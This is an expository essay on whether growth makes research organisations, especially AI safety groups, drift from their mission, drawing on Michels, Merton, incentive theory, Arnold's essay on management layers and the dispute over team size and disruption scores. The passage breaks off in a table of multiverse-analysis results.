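# Whether growth turns a research organisation away from its mission

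## The claim and how cases can test it

Some research groups exist to bring about a particular outcome. Many of them work in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems. They include university institutes, non-profits and teams inside companies, and some began with a handful of people. When such a group gets funding, it tends to hire, because more people can do more of the work.

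A common worry about hiring is that a group grows to have more impact but becomes a set of teams, careers and funding ties. A team leader wants the team to continue, a researcher wants results that will count at the next promotion, and a funder wants to see the work it paid for. Each wish is reasonable, but the worry is that nobody makes sure that together they serve the founders' original purpose.

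An organisation's mission is the outcome in the world that it says it exists to bring about. Growth is an increase in staff, budget or management layers, where a layer is a level of managers between the head of the organisation and the people who do the work. These three don't always increase together. Suppose the head and every other manager have a span of control of seven, meaning that seven people report to each of them. The head can then lead seven researchers directly, up to 49 with one layer of managers, and up to 343 with two. A group could therefore grow from seven researchers to 35 and add only one layer, or double its spending on computers and add none.

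The worry is that growth strengthens own incentives until they cause mission drift. Own incentives are the rewards that staff or the organisation gain from survival, income, status or promotion, whether or not the mission benefits. Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's decisions away from its mission that new evidence about the mission does not explain. It can happen through goal displacement, in which people come to treat a means, such as a rule, a metric or the organisation itself, as the end.

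In AI safety writing, the essay closest to this claim is *Recursive Middle Manager Hell*, which other posts were already citing on 1 January 2023. It argues that each new layer of management puts more people out of touch with the problem the organisation is meant to solve, and that the organisation becomes less connected to its original goals. It barely discusses funders. Its evidence is five anecdotes, and it calls its own arguments "pretty abstract and handwavy" and asks sceptical readers what data would change their minds.

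### Always, usually, or under stated conditions

People who worry that growth causes mission drift may mean that it always does, that it usually does, or that it does under conditions they can name.

*Recursive Middle Manager Hell* comes closest to the "usually" version of the claim. Its author thinks that a chief executive who tries hard to prevent the decay will probably still get it in the parts of the company that nobody is watching, but accepts large organisations for reasonably simple tasks done at scale. *Don't grow your org fast*, by a long-time employee of Lightcone, the organisation behind the web forum LessWrong, is milder. It says that growth "always has costs" but can still be right if it is slow enough. These costs include slower coordination and time spent on hiring, which an organisation can bear without changing its aims, so the fact that growth always has costs would not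 mean that it always causes drift.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, gives a conditional version of the claim in *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*. In one of his parables, a scientist's new field attracts so many people seeking easy publications that the original problems stay unsolved. He advises concentrating power only with a real plan for defending it from corruption and adversaries. His example of someone with such a plan is George Washington, who gave up office and left behind a working system of government. A reader commented that well-coordinated groups are harder to capture than scattered ones, since conquerors have so often divided their opponents. Habryka largely agreed, and replied that the weak form of organisation is the loose movement that gathers resources quickly and has no formal membership or courts. If he is right, size matters less than how a group admits members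 and governs itself, and a small open group may be easier to capture than a large closed one.

Each version of the claim needs a different kind of evidence. One clear counterexample is enough to disprove the version that growth always turns a research organisation away from its mission. A clear counterexample would be an organisation that grew a great deal, then faced a serious conflict between its mission and its own interest, and chose the mission.

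"Usually" makes this a claim about frequencies, which a handful of well-known cases cannot settle, partly because writers pick the dramatic ones. Testing it also requires a comparison with groups that stay small. Suppose that seven in ten research groups drift from their mission within fifteen years, whether or not they grow. "Growing groups usually drift" would then be true, even though growth had nothing to do with it. And if growing groups did drift more often, the drift could have caused the growth. *Don't grow your org fast* suggests, in a section marked as more speculative, that people hire partly because headcount looks like success and justifies grander titles and higher pay. Where that holds, self-interest came first and led to the growth.

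The conditional version of the claim, that growth causes drift under certain conditions, is the most useful and the easiest to fit to the evidence after the fact. Anyone defending it has to name the conditions before looking at how a case turned out, and outsiders must be able to observe whether those conditions were present. "Growth causes drift where leaders do not care enough about the mission" fits every possible record, because any drift can be taken as proof that the leaders did not care enough.

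### Two ways of saving "always"

Someone who claims that growth always causes drift can answer a counterexample by saying that the organisation has not drifted yet. This is a natural answer, and Habryka gives a version of it for Singapore. Output per head there grew thirtyfold in thirty years under Lee Kuan Yew, and the country continued to thrive under his son, but Habryka worries about the third generation of leaders and wonders whether Singapore has already peaked. He may be right, but a worry about the future is not evidence about the past, and without a date no record of good conduct could ever refute it. Elsewhere in the same discussion he makes a forecast that can be proved wrong, because it has a date. He would be more surprised than not if, in ten years, LessWrong were still roughly aligned with the culture he wants for it. "Not yet" is worth considering when it comes with a date,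 or when the organisation has so far faced no real conflict between mission and interest.

The claim also becomes untestable if every change counts as drift. Almost any organisation that lasts fifteen years will have dropped projects, changed its methods and rewritten its website, so a strict enough judge can always find something. Even people who think alike struggle to agree on a counterexample. When Habryka said he could think of almost no online communities that had stayed true to their founders, a reader proposed Wikipedia. Another replied that it had lost its way about ten years ago, and others cited politically motivated edits, though several of the critics still thought it did a great deal of good. They disagreed about Wikipedia's original purpose as well as how it had changed.

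### Drift and the things that resemble it

Management scholars have had the same trouble with the word "drift". *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) notes that some research treats inconsistent action as damaging to an organisation's reputation and its supporters' commitment, while other research treats it as adaptation that the organisation needs to survive. The paper's own theory concerns how outsiders come to perceive drift and how organisations might respond, and it allows for good drift as well as bad. Grimes (2019), writing for investors in *Barron's*, called the assumption that new directions do harm "lazy and often false". The claim about growth needs a narrower meaning, because if drift includes sensible adaptation, evidence that growing organisations drift is no reason for concern.

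Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz objected in a reply, *Anchors Aweigh?*, that scholars need a theory of "mission" before they can have one of "drift". This matters in practice because published wording alone is a poor guide to an organisation's mission. Grimes observes that big banks caught up in the 2008 financial crisis had mission statements about integrity and trust, and took the risks anyway. Wording can also change more than the goals do. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University that studied long-term threats and prospects, put at least eight versions of its goal on its website between 2005 and 2020. Yet Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, judges that the goals stayed fairly clear throughout. He worked there, so he has a stake in that judgement, but readers can compare the versions, and most of the differences are in tone.

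So testing the claim means looking at decisions and the reasons for them. After a reasoned change of plan, an organisation pursues the same mission in a different way. Around 2010 the Oxford institute turned from the ethics of human enhancement towards AI, because its researchers had come to think that enhancement would matter much less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. That reason appeals to the mission, but such reasons are easy to compose afterwards, so they carry more weight if people gave them before the change and if acting on them meant giving something up. Lightcone's turn in the years after it relaunched LessWrong in 2017–2018 is a fair example. Habryka concluded that online discussion was no longer what the community most lacked, and all but one of a team of five or six left software they knew how to build and went to work on an in-person venue.

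The employee who tells this story doubts that an organisation of forty engineers, or perhaps even twenty, could have changed direction in the same way. It would probably have stuck to what it knew. This is a guess, but it shows why it is a mistake to treat sticking to a plan as loyalty to the mission. A large group that continues with its original plan after the evidence has gone against it may also be drifting, because its decisions come from habit and no longer serve the mission.

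Pressure from a host or funder also differs from drift. The Oxford institute did some less relevant work to win academic grants when it had only three salaried researchers besides its director, so growth cannot have been the cause. A group was only constrained if it returns to its own questions once it has freer money, but it has drifted if it carries on with the funder's questions because its staff now have careers in them.

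Failure is often confused with mission drift, but drift concerns what an organisation's decisions aim at, not what they achieve. A laboratory may spend ten years and a large budget on an honest attempt at the right problem and find nothing, or it may close because it quarrelled with its university, and neither outcome is evidence that it stopped pursuing its mission.

### Why AI safety is a hard place to tell them apart

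A company that makes a physical product finds out fairly soon whether it works and whether anyone buys it. Research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, has no comparable feedback. *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* describes the field's feedback as very poor and says its members are not sure what counts as progress. It also says that much of what might help with alignment makes AI more capable, and so may bring the danger closer. The essay doesn't measure this, but the logic is easy to follow. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in one respect and also easier to sell. An organisation that assigns staff to such a method may be serving its mission, its revenue or both, and an observer can't tell which from the decision alone.

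There is also no neutral party to ask. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem, and may have lost some of academia's strengths when they left its baggage behind. Habryka's rough personal estimate is that more than half of the field's people, weighted by talent, work at the companies building the most advanced systems. He believes those companies' incentives strongly influence prevailing opinion about how hard alignment is and how well it is going. If his estimate is even partly right, it undermines the distinction between drift and reasoned change, because the "new evidence" that would justify a change of plan comes largely from people who stand to gain from the change.

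### Five questions for each case

A decision can test the claim only when an organisation's mission and its self-interest favour different choices, so the questions for each organisation focus on such decisions. In most decisions, the two favour the same choice. Accepting a large unrestricted grant, for example, serves both, so neither the non-profit nor an observer can learn from it which one the non-profit puts first.

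1. What was the mission? The wording should predate the decision under dispute. Some organisations also put it into law, as a public benefit corporation does: this is a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.
2. How much did the organisation grow, and in what respect? Staff, budget and layers need separate answers. Departures matter as well, above all a spin-out, a team that leaves its parent to become a separate organisation.
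3. Who paid? Resource dependence is the influence that those who supply money, staff, computing power or access gain over an organisation, and it can change sharply while headcount stands still.
4. When did the mission conflict with the organisation's interest? A good answer names a date and a choice, such as whether to delay a product, refuse a contract or close a programme that employed people.
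5. Which won?

*Recursive Middle Manager Hell* gives a small example of the last two. Its author was working at Spotify, the music-streaming company, on a tool to give new employees the right software permissions when he discovered that a colleague in another office was building an overlapping one. The company would have been better off merging the projects or stopping one. But each man felt more important with his own project, and the author was struck by how easily he found arguments for keeping his. Both projects continued for about another year, and neither tool was ever quite finished. The author did not want to waste the company's money, and his reasons seemed good to him at the time. What people chose is therefore better evidence than their explanations for choosing it.

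The same questions apply to groups that stayed small, which have their own incentives too. A reader of Habryka's essay described LessWrong as having a "bus factor" of one, meaning that losing Habryka alone would be enough to stop it. Lightcone has him manage almost everyone on its core team so that he keeps sight of the work, but this can make him a bottleneck. In a group like that, nobody is in a position to overrule the founder, so the founder's interests and blind spots become the organisation's. Small groups can also depend on a single source of money. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* is an essay on the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources and pays for much AI safety work. It asks what happens if employees of the AI company Anthropic become the main donors to the organisations meant to oversee the company. An overseer with five staff would be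 as exposed as one with fifty, and possibly more exposed if the larger one had used its growth to find a second funder.

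## How growth could give an organisation its own incentives

If growth turns an organisation away from its mission, it must do so indirectly, by changing things such as who can overrule the leaders or which work earns a promotion. Since 1911, social scientists have proposed several ways this could happen, mostly after studying political parties, government offices and companies. Each depends on conditions that research groups may not meet.

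### Leaders whom nobody can replace

The sociologist Robert Michels was an active member of Germany's Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907. It was the first socialist party in the world to reach a million members, and although it professed democracy, a small group of officials ran it. *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1966), an extract from his 1911 book, sets out step by step his explanation for this, which became famous as the "iron law of oligarchy".

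Ten thousand members cannot meet to discuss every decision, so they choose delegates. At first they control the delegates closely. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a leader needed four-fifths of the vote to take office and written authority signed by every member to negotiate with employers. As the organisation grows, its business requires a knowledge of law, finance and procedure that paid officials acquire but members with other jobs have no time to learn. The members now receive summary reports, and their control over the officials becomes, in Michels's words, "purely fictitious". Officials who are hard to replace can also win arguments by threatening to leave. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after a dispute with the party's members over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them. Michels considered the indispensability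 of leaders the main cause of oligarchy.

Leaders who escape control cause mission drift only if they use their freedom for something other than the mission, and Michels saw a reason why they might. The party ran a school in Berlin for future officials. Of 141 students he counted, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found posts in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. A party post spared its holder from factory work, so anyone who had one had a strong interest in the party's survival. As a result, according to the encyclopedia article *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, the party became an end in itself for its small elite and was no longer a means to revolution.

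In 1943 Seymour Martin Lipset, then a student at Columbia University, wrote a term paper about the International Typographical Union, which did not fit the iron law of oligarchy. The union, which organised North American printers, was large, yet two political parties competed for office inside it. Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman later turned the paper into a book, *Union Democracy* (1956), with a survey of 434 New York printers. They compared men of similar background in different surroundings, such as large and small print shops, and found large and consistent differences in how the men behaved. Lipset (1988) later wrote that the union's political system showed the iron law could be broken.

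One such union is enough to refute the claim that large organisations always become oligarchies, but it is less useful as a model to copy. AcaWiki's *Union democracy*, a summary of the book, notes that Lipset and his co-authors attributed the union's democracy to a combination of factors, including the printers' status and culture, fair access to political resources within the union, and lasting internal divisions. They mostly compared factors two at a time, so they could not estimate how much each one contributed.

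Later readers have also softened the law. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts the weaker claim that professional officials tend to dominate large parties. May's *Democracy, Organization, Michels* (2013, first printed in 1965) suggests that Michels thought organisation and democracy were compatible. This is hard to reconcile with Michels's statement that oligarchy affects every organisation, "be it socialist or even anarchist".

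A research non-profit rarely has voting members, and its founders usually hold the power from the first day. Its trustees and funders are in the position of Michels's party members. They too depend on summary reports, which leave out more as the organisation grows. But growth can also make leaders easier to replace. A board can hardly dismiss the founder of a group of five if all the work depends on that founder, but it has a choice in a group of fifty with two capable deputies. So the cause Michels considered most important, the difficulty of replacing leaders, can weaken as a research group grows. An outsider can check this by asking who would run the organisation if its head left tomorrow.

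### Rules that become the purpose

Lipset wrote his term paper for the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1940 had published his own essay on how organisations lose sight of their aims. That essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957), describes goal displacement in an office full of conscientious people.

An office that handles thousands of cases needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules. To be safe, it instils more devotion to the rules than the work needs, and the staff come to value the rules for their own sake. When a case arises that nobody foresaw, the habits that made the office efficient can lead to a bad decision. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot on Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen applied to become an American citizen in 1927, but the naturalisation bureau refused him because the expedition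 had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, although he had spent that time on a ship under the American flag as a member of an American expedition.

Nobody in this story gained anything from the refusal, but Merton thought careers make the problem worse, because promotion by seniority and a pension reward people for staying out of trouble. He also described officials who defended their shared interests by withholding information from a newly elected superior, or by giving him more documents than he could absorb. But he warned against attributing all resistance to change to self-interest, and thought pride in a familiar way of working was perhaps more important. An organisation can therefore drift from its mission through goal displacement even if its staff have no selfish reason to let it.

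Merton was writing about bureaucracies with fixed rules and lifelong careers. Many small research groups don't meet these conditions, because they have short contracts and few rules, but growth can bring them closer. Six researchers can decide over lunch whether a result is too dangerous to publish, while sixty will probably need a review form. The form may work well for years. Goal displacement would begin when a reviewer approved a dangerous result because the form was complete, and believed the job was done well. Informal decisions have their own weakness, since the most senior person may simply get his way. Merton acknowledged that formal rules protect subordinates from this kind of arbitrary treatment by their superiors.

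### Work that managers can count

A measure of performance, like a rule, can displace the end it was meant to serve. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave economists a precise way to think about such measures. Economic theory recommended rewarding people for what they produce, yet employment contracts very often specify a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom used a model to explain why a fixed wage can be the better choice even when the employer can measure output well and the staff respond strongly to incentives.

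The explanation depends on people having more than one task. Suppose a researcher divides a 40-hour week between writing papers and checking whether the work would help with the real problem. A manager can count the papers but cannot see the checking. The researcher is willing to work the 40 hours for a salary and finds both tasks equally tiring. Suppose also that the week's value to the mission is the hours spent on papers multiplied by the hours spent on checking, so neither task is useful without the other.

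1. On a fixed salary, the researcher has no reason to prefer either task and agrees to the manager's request to divide the week equally. The week is worth 20 × 20 = 400.
2. The manager, hoping for more output, adds a bonus for papers.
3. Each hour that the researcher moves from checking to papers now brings in more money for the same effort. This is true of every hour, so all 40 go into papers.
4. The week is worth 40 × 0 = 0. A smaller bonus would do the same damage, because even a penny an hour is enough to tip the choice. The best bonus is no bonus.

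Real jobs are less extreme. For those, and leaving aside the risk that a noisy measure creates for the employee, the model leads to a simple rule:

best bonus = value of one more hour of measured work − value of the unmeasured work it displaces

If an extra hour on papers is worth £50 and takes half an hour away from checking, which is worth £60 an hour, the best bonus is £50 − £30 = £20. If it takes a whole hour away from checking, the best bonus is £50 − £60 = −£10, so the employer would do better to discourage papers.

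Most researchers in a mission-driven group care about the result as well as their pay, and the 40-hour example can include this. Suppose the bonus is *b* pounds for each hour on papers, and the researcher personally values each unit of the week's result at *v* pounds. The researcher then does best by spending 20 + *b*/(2*v*) hours on papers, up to the full 40. With a bonus of £10 and a personal value of £1, that means 25 hours on papers and 15 on checking, and the week is worth 375. A researcher who cares half as much chooses 30 and 10, which is worth 300. One who cares a quarter as much does no checking, and the week is worth nothing. A bonus that did little harm among devoted founders may therefore do a lot of harm among later recruits if they care less.

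Few non-profits pay staff by the paper, but promotions and grant renewals can have the same effect. Raymond Arnold's *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* describes a friend of his at Google whose manager recommended a new project to her because it was concrete and would look good for her career. The manager meant this as a favour, and the value of the project itself did not come up.

An organisation risks drifting from its mission when the people who hand out rewards can see only part of the work. In a group of six, the head can usually see the checking as well as the papers. Growth creates this risk if it moves promotion decisions to someone who sees only the papers. The same risk can arise in a group of three if its funder counts publications. But growth also makes it easier to remedy the problem by giving countable and uncountable work to different people, so that nobody gains by neglecting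 one for the other. A group of three seldom has enough people to do this.

### Money, equipment and imitation

Merton noticed that modern scientists depend on whoever owns their equipment. A physicist does not own a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and so has to work for an institution that does. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed a theory of resource dependence for whole organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). In their account, a supplier's influence depends on how badly the organisation needs the resource, how freely the supplier can decide who gets it and how it is used, and whether the organisation could get it elsewhere.

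Growth can quickly increase an organisation's need for continued funding. A group that spends £1 million a year and has £1 million in reserve could break with its only funder and survive for a year. If its spending rises to £4 million and its reserve stays the same, it could survive for only three months. Many more people would also lose their salaries, which makes it harder to refuse the funder on principle. But if four funders each provide a quarter of the £4 million, the group could survive losing one, though with difficulty.

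Dependence can also increase without hiring. A theoretical group that takes up experiments on advanced AI systems needs computing power and access to the systems, and only a few companies can supply both. OpenAI's need for capital is the best-known example of the pressure such costs can create. Whether the pressure leads to drift depends on what the supplier wants. A funder who shares the mission may hold a group to it when the staff would prefer more comfortable work.

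Suppliers are also one reason why organisations in the same field become alike. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that sensible people make their organisations more similar while trying to change them. They distinguished three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from those with power over an organisation, as when a major funder asks for five-year plans and every grantee hires someone to write them. Mimetic pressure arises when people are unsure what works and copy a better-known organisation. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members take the same idea of a proper career from one employer to the next.

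DiMaggio and Powell linked these pressures to conditions such as dependence on a few suppliers, vague goals, uncertain methods and a professional workforce, but not to size. AI safety has vague measures of success and uncertain methods, so a group of five may imitate other organisations as readily as a group of fifty. Growth adds to the pressure mainly through recruitment, because experienced recruits bring the habits of their previous employers. Those habits can be very different. Arnold described an alignment researcher who was used to asking colleagues "why do you believe that?" and moved to an organisation where people took the question as aggressive. Arnold did not blame middle managers for this, and thought many human cultures are like that by default.

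Becoming more like other organisations can be harmless or even helpful. *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, offers some evidence of both the benefit and the danger. Gamson recorded whether each group gained acceptance as a legitimate voice, and whether the people it spoke for gained the advantages it sought. Groups with a bureaucratic structure succeeded more often, but elites also co-opted them more often, meaning that the groups won acceptance without the advantages.

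Both findings may have the same explanation. A group with officers who can sign an agreement and keep it is worth both negotiating with and buying off. But the study concerns formal structure, which is only loosely related to headcount, and scholars disagree about how to define success for a protest movement. Groups with better prospects may also have found it easier to build an office. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward went further in *Poor People's Movements* (1977), arguing that poor people gain more from disruption than from building organisations. Most later scholars of protest rejected the idea that organisation is harmful. If Gamson's pattern holds for research groups, refusing all formal structure protects a group from co-optation but lowers its chance of success.

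### Layers of managers

*Recursive Middle Manager Hell* combines several of these mechanisms and ties them to layers of management. It draws on a series of essays by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who based them on *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall's study of managers in large American corporations. Arnold took from the series one idea that he thought could stand alone.

Arnold starts with a company that has a head and one worker making widgets. The worker sees whether the widgets work, and the head sees whether they sell. A manager between them sees neither result directly but talks to both people. With two layers of managers, the upper layer learns about the work only from the lower layer. Upper managers have to base promotions on rough signs of progress, and lower managers learn to produce those signs. With three layers, the managers in the middle deal only with other managers.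 They are hard to evaluate, and the ones who put their careers first tend to rise. Those managers then decide who else will rise, and they choose people like themselves.

The word "recursive" refers to the way each generation of staff, in Arnold's account, adapts to the culture that the last one left. People begin by doing work that looks valuable, whether or not it is. Their successors pretend to do such work, and eventually the pretence becomes so normal that nobody thinks of it as pretending. He treats each stage as a separate hypothesis that a reader can reject, but thinks it fairly likely that all of them happen at least sometimes. He also expects the process to be hard to reverse, because the managers who would have to change the culture owe their positions to it.

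Arnold accepts that a sceptic could fairly ask how common and how strong these problems are. Without an answer, a founder cannot tell whether an extra layer of management reduces a group's value to the mission by 2% or by half. Jackall's book cannot answer the question, because it covers companies that Arnold describes as having many layers and extreme problems, and extreme cases are a poor guide to what usually happens.

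One reader, who had spent more than ten years as a middle manager in organisations of over a thousand people, had seen things like most of Arnold's anecdotes happen but still defended the job. In his example, the people who make a widget want it blue because blue is easier to produce, marketing wants it red because red sells, and logistics wants it smaller so that it stacks better. No team can settle the matter alone, and the head of a large company should not spend time on it, so middle managers have to compare the options. Two of the teams will probably come away thinking that the managers have no clue. The reader also warned against heads who try to do both jobs, especially former widget makers whose knowledge is out of date. A commenter on *Don't grow your org fast* similarly argued that coordination is such a tight constraint that anything which loosens it is often worth a good deal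 of damage elsewhere.

The layers in Arnold's model can be used to calculate how large an organisation must be before the model fully applies. The model's distinctive feature is a manager who reports to someone other than the head and supervises only other managers. This requires at least three middle layers, because with two, everyone in the upper layer reports to the head and everyone in the lower layer supervises researchers. If every manager has the same span of control *s*, an organisation with *m* middle layers can hold at most 1 + *s* + *s*² + … + *s*^(*m*+1) people, including the head and the managers.

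| Span of control | Most people with one middle layer | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 40 | 121 |
| 4 | 21 | 85 | 341 |
| 7 | 57 | 400 | 2,801 |

With a span of seven, an organisation needs a third middle layer once it has more than 400 people and fills that layer at 2,801. With a span of four, it needs the third layer once it has more than 85 people and fills it at 341. One of Arnold's anecdotes comes from a company of about 500, which is large enough to need three middle layers with a span of seven. A manager there distorted his team's figures, and a member of the team waited months before telling his superior, who was too busy to act.

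A group of forty is too small to need managers who work out of contact with both the head and the researchers. It needs one middle layer if each manager supervises seven people and two if each supervises four, and two are still just enough if each supervises three. So unless the group creates more layers than it needs, the insulated managers of Arnold's model can't be the reason it drifts from its mission.

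Other losses begin at much smaller sizes. *Don't grow your org fast* estimates that four people who spend a lot of time together can share a detailed understanding of their work. Meetings of the whole group get a little worse at five to eight people, and by ten or twelve the group has to split up. Bad news also gets lost at each layer of management. If each manager passes on 80% of it, the head of the organisation hears 64% through two layers and 51% through three. These losses lead to worse decisions, but they don't give anyone a reason to prefer the organisation's survival to its mission.

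A group could try to avoid extra layers by giving each manager more people, which also makes it safer to report a bad manager. In a skip-level meeting, an employee talks privately with the boss's boss. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that one of six subordinates can speak openly there because the boss will not know who complained, but one of only two would be easy to identify.

### Who joins, who leaves and who rises

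Growth can also change a group by changing who is in it. Suppose ten founders all put the mission first, and each hires a team of seven. Of the 70 recruits, 60% also put the mission first. The group of 80 then has 10 + 42 = 52 such people, or 65%. If it had instead hired 700 people with the same 60% share, the group's share would be 60.6%. More hiring brings the group's share closer to 60%, but dilution alone cannot push it lower, because 60% of each new intake puts the mission first.

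The quality of recruits can fall if a group hires in a hurry. *Don't grow your org fast* warns that people who have not yet absorbed a group's culture may start choosing and training the next recruits. Lightcone once traced a website failure to a decision by a job candidate on a work trial. The team member who approved it was fairly new and had not learned one of the organisation's core principles.

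If people who put the mission first leave at a different rate from the others, their share of the group can settle well above or below their share of new recruits. Suppose the group stays at 80 people. Each year 20% of those who put the mission first leave, perhaps in disappointment, along with 10% of the others, and 60% of the replacements put the mission first. The share eventually settles at 43%. If the two departure rates are swapped, perhaps because people who mainly want money find better-paid jobs elsewhere, it settles at 75%, which is higher than when the hiring stopped.

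Promotion has a similar effect on the people who make the decisions. Suppose ten of the 80 staff become team leaders. If commitment makes no difference to their chances, about 65% of the leaders will put the mission first, like the staff as a whole. If staff who don't put the mission first are twice as likely to be promoted, perhaps because they choose work that managers can count, the figure falls to 48%. If the leaders then hire people like themselves, as Arnold expects, the next intake will be less committed than the last.

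Departures and promotions leave a record, so outsiders can check much of this much more easily than they can measure how much anyone cares about the mission. They can find out who resigned and what reasons they gave, and compare the earlier work of people who were promoted with that of people who were not.

The hope of promotion can also drive hiring. *Don't grow your org fast* explains this with the writer Scott Alexander's idea about subcultures. Not everyone in a subculture can have high status at once, but everyone can expect to have it later if enough new people keep joining. The essay applies this to organisations, where a larger staff means more teams to lead. The staff needed to keep this promise grows very quickly. If each of ten founders is to lead a team of seven, the group must grow to 80. If all 80 are then to lead teams of their own, it must grow to 640. At some point the growth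 stops, and people who joined hoping to lead a team have to compete for the existing posts.

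## What studies of team and laboratory size have measured

Michels, Merton and Arnold explained how size might change an organisation, but none of them measured how much. Researchers who study science have measured effects of size, mostly by counting each paper's authors and asking whether small teams do more original work than large ones. These studies don't measure whether an organisation kept to its mission, but a founder deciding whether to hire could easily take the results as a reason to stay small, so the strength of the evidence matters.

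### Scoring a paper by what later authors cite with it

The best-known result comes from *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), which analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Citation counts don't show whether a much-cited paper opened a new line of research or completed an old one, so the study used the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. The index depends on whether people who cite a paper also cite the work that paper built on.

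The index sorts later papers into three groups:

- nᵢ is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- nⱼ is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references.
- nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The score is then D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ).

Suppose six later papers cite a paper but none of its references, two cite both, and four cite only its references. Then D = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 4) = 4/12 = 0.33, which makes the paper moderately disruptive. D reaches its maximum of 1 when every later paper cites the paper without its references, and its minimum of −1 when every later paper cites both, which means the paper developed existing work. A paper with a low score can still be important. For example, a 1995 paper reported the production of a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of very cold matter, from sodium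 atoms. Later papers nearly always cited it together with earlier work, yet it contributed to a Nobel Prize.

Wu, Wang and Evans found that disruption falls as teams grow. An earlier version of their study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), covered more than 50 million works. Disruption was 70% lower for papers by teams of fifty than for papers by single authors, and the same comparison showed a drop of 30% for patents and 50% for software. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption.

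Scientists who like working alone may be more original, so Wu and colleagues also compared papers by the same scientist. About two-thirds of the effect remained, and more than 60% remained when they also accounted for each paper's broad topic. They acknowledged that this might still miss differences between projects. For example, a biologist might try out a strange idea with one friend and join a team of twelve for a planned follow-up study, and both papers would be counted under the same scientist and topic.

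The effect also looks much smaller in the index's own units. When the same scientist worked in a larger team, D fell by 0.00018 for each extra member, so ten extra members would lower it by about 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. The falls of 30% to 70% come from percentiles, which rank each work against the others. Most papers score so close to zero that a tiny change in D can move a paper past many others.

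The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, but the data on papers covered only journals. AI research is one of these fields, so the result might not apply to an AI safety group even if it is sound for science in general.

### Missing references and long reference lists

When a database contains no references for a paper, no later paper can count towards nⱼ or nₖ, so a single citation gives it the index's maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, inspected 100 such papers and found that 93 had references that the database had missed.

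Holst and his co-authors were criticising a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, not the finding about teams. The paper reported that science as a whole had become less disruptive since 1945. Holst and his co-authors attributed the decline to better records, because older papers are more likely to lack recorded references. The missing references could also distort comparisons of team size, since older papers tend to have fewer authors.

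Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that when they removed every paper without references, average disruption still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of their critics' sample was not research, and that it included 456 *For Dummies* guides. *Nature* published the criticism and a reply on 12 August 2026. By then the critics claimed in their title only that data faults "can partially drive" the measured decline, although their university, VUB in Brussels, still announced that almost all of the decline disappears after correction. INSEAD, Park's business school, announced that a large decline remains. Whoever is right about the trend, studies of team size should leave out papers with no recorded references, and most of the later ones do.

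Long reference lists are a more serious problem for the finding about teams. Suppose the paper in the worked example had also cited a popular statistical method, and that 88 later papers cited the method but not the paper itself. Then nₖ would rise from 4 to 92, and D would fall from 0.33 to 4/100 = 0.04, although nobody had used the paper any differently.

Articles in *Nature* had 7 references on average in 1970 and 51 in 2020, according to Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. They tested how longer reference lists affect the index by studying the journal *PNAS*, which in 2011 began to publish some of its articles in a longer, online-only format. The long articles had 39% more references but were otherwise very similar. Their disruption scores were closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference.

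Larger teams also tend to cite more papers, so a link between team size and low disruption could be a side effect of longer reference lists. Petersen and colleagues therefore analysed 7.8 million articles and controlled for the number of references and citations. With those controls, teams of 25 scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on disruption than teams of two. If scores followed a bell curve, a random paper from the larger teams would be more disruptive than a random paper from the smaller ones about 52.5% of the time. They described an effect of this size as noise.

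### Why the same data give opposite answers

Lingfei Wu, the lead author of the original study, defended it with two colleagues in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). They reproduced the positive result that Petersen and his co-authors had found, but attributed it to counting only the citations from a paper's first five years, which misses the late attention that small teams' papers often attract. When they counted citations over ten years or more, larger teams again scored lower. They found the same when they scored a single set of 676,831 papers from 2005 both ways.

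Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, investigated which choices of method produced the disagreement. They ran every combination of the disputed choices on 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005 with complete reference data, mostly in the natural sciences and medicine.

| Result for larger teams | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Significantly less disruptive | 222 |
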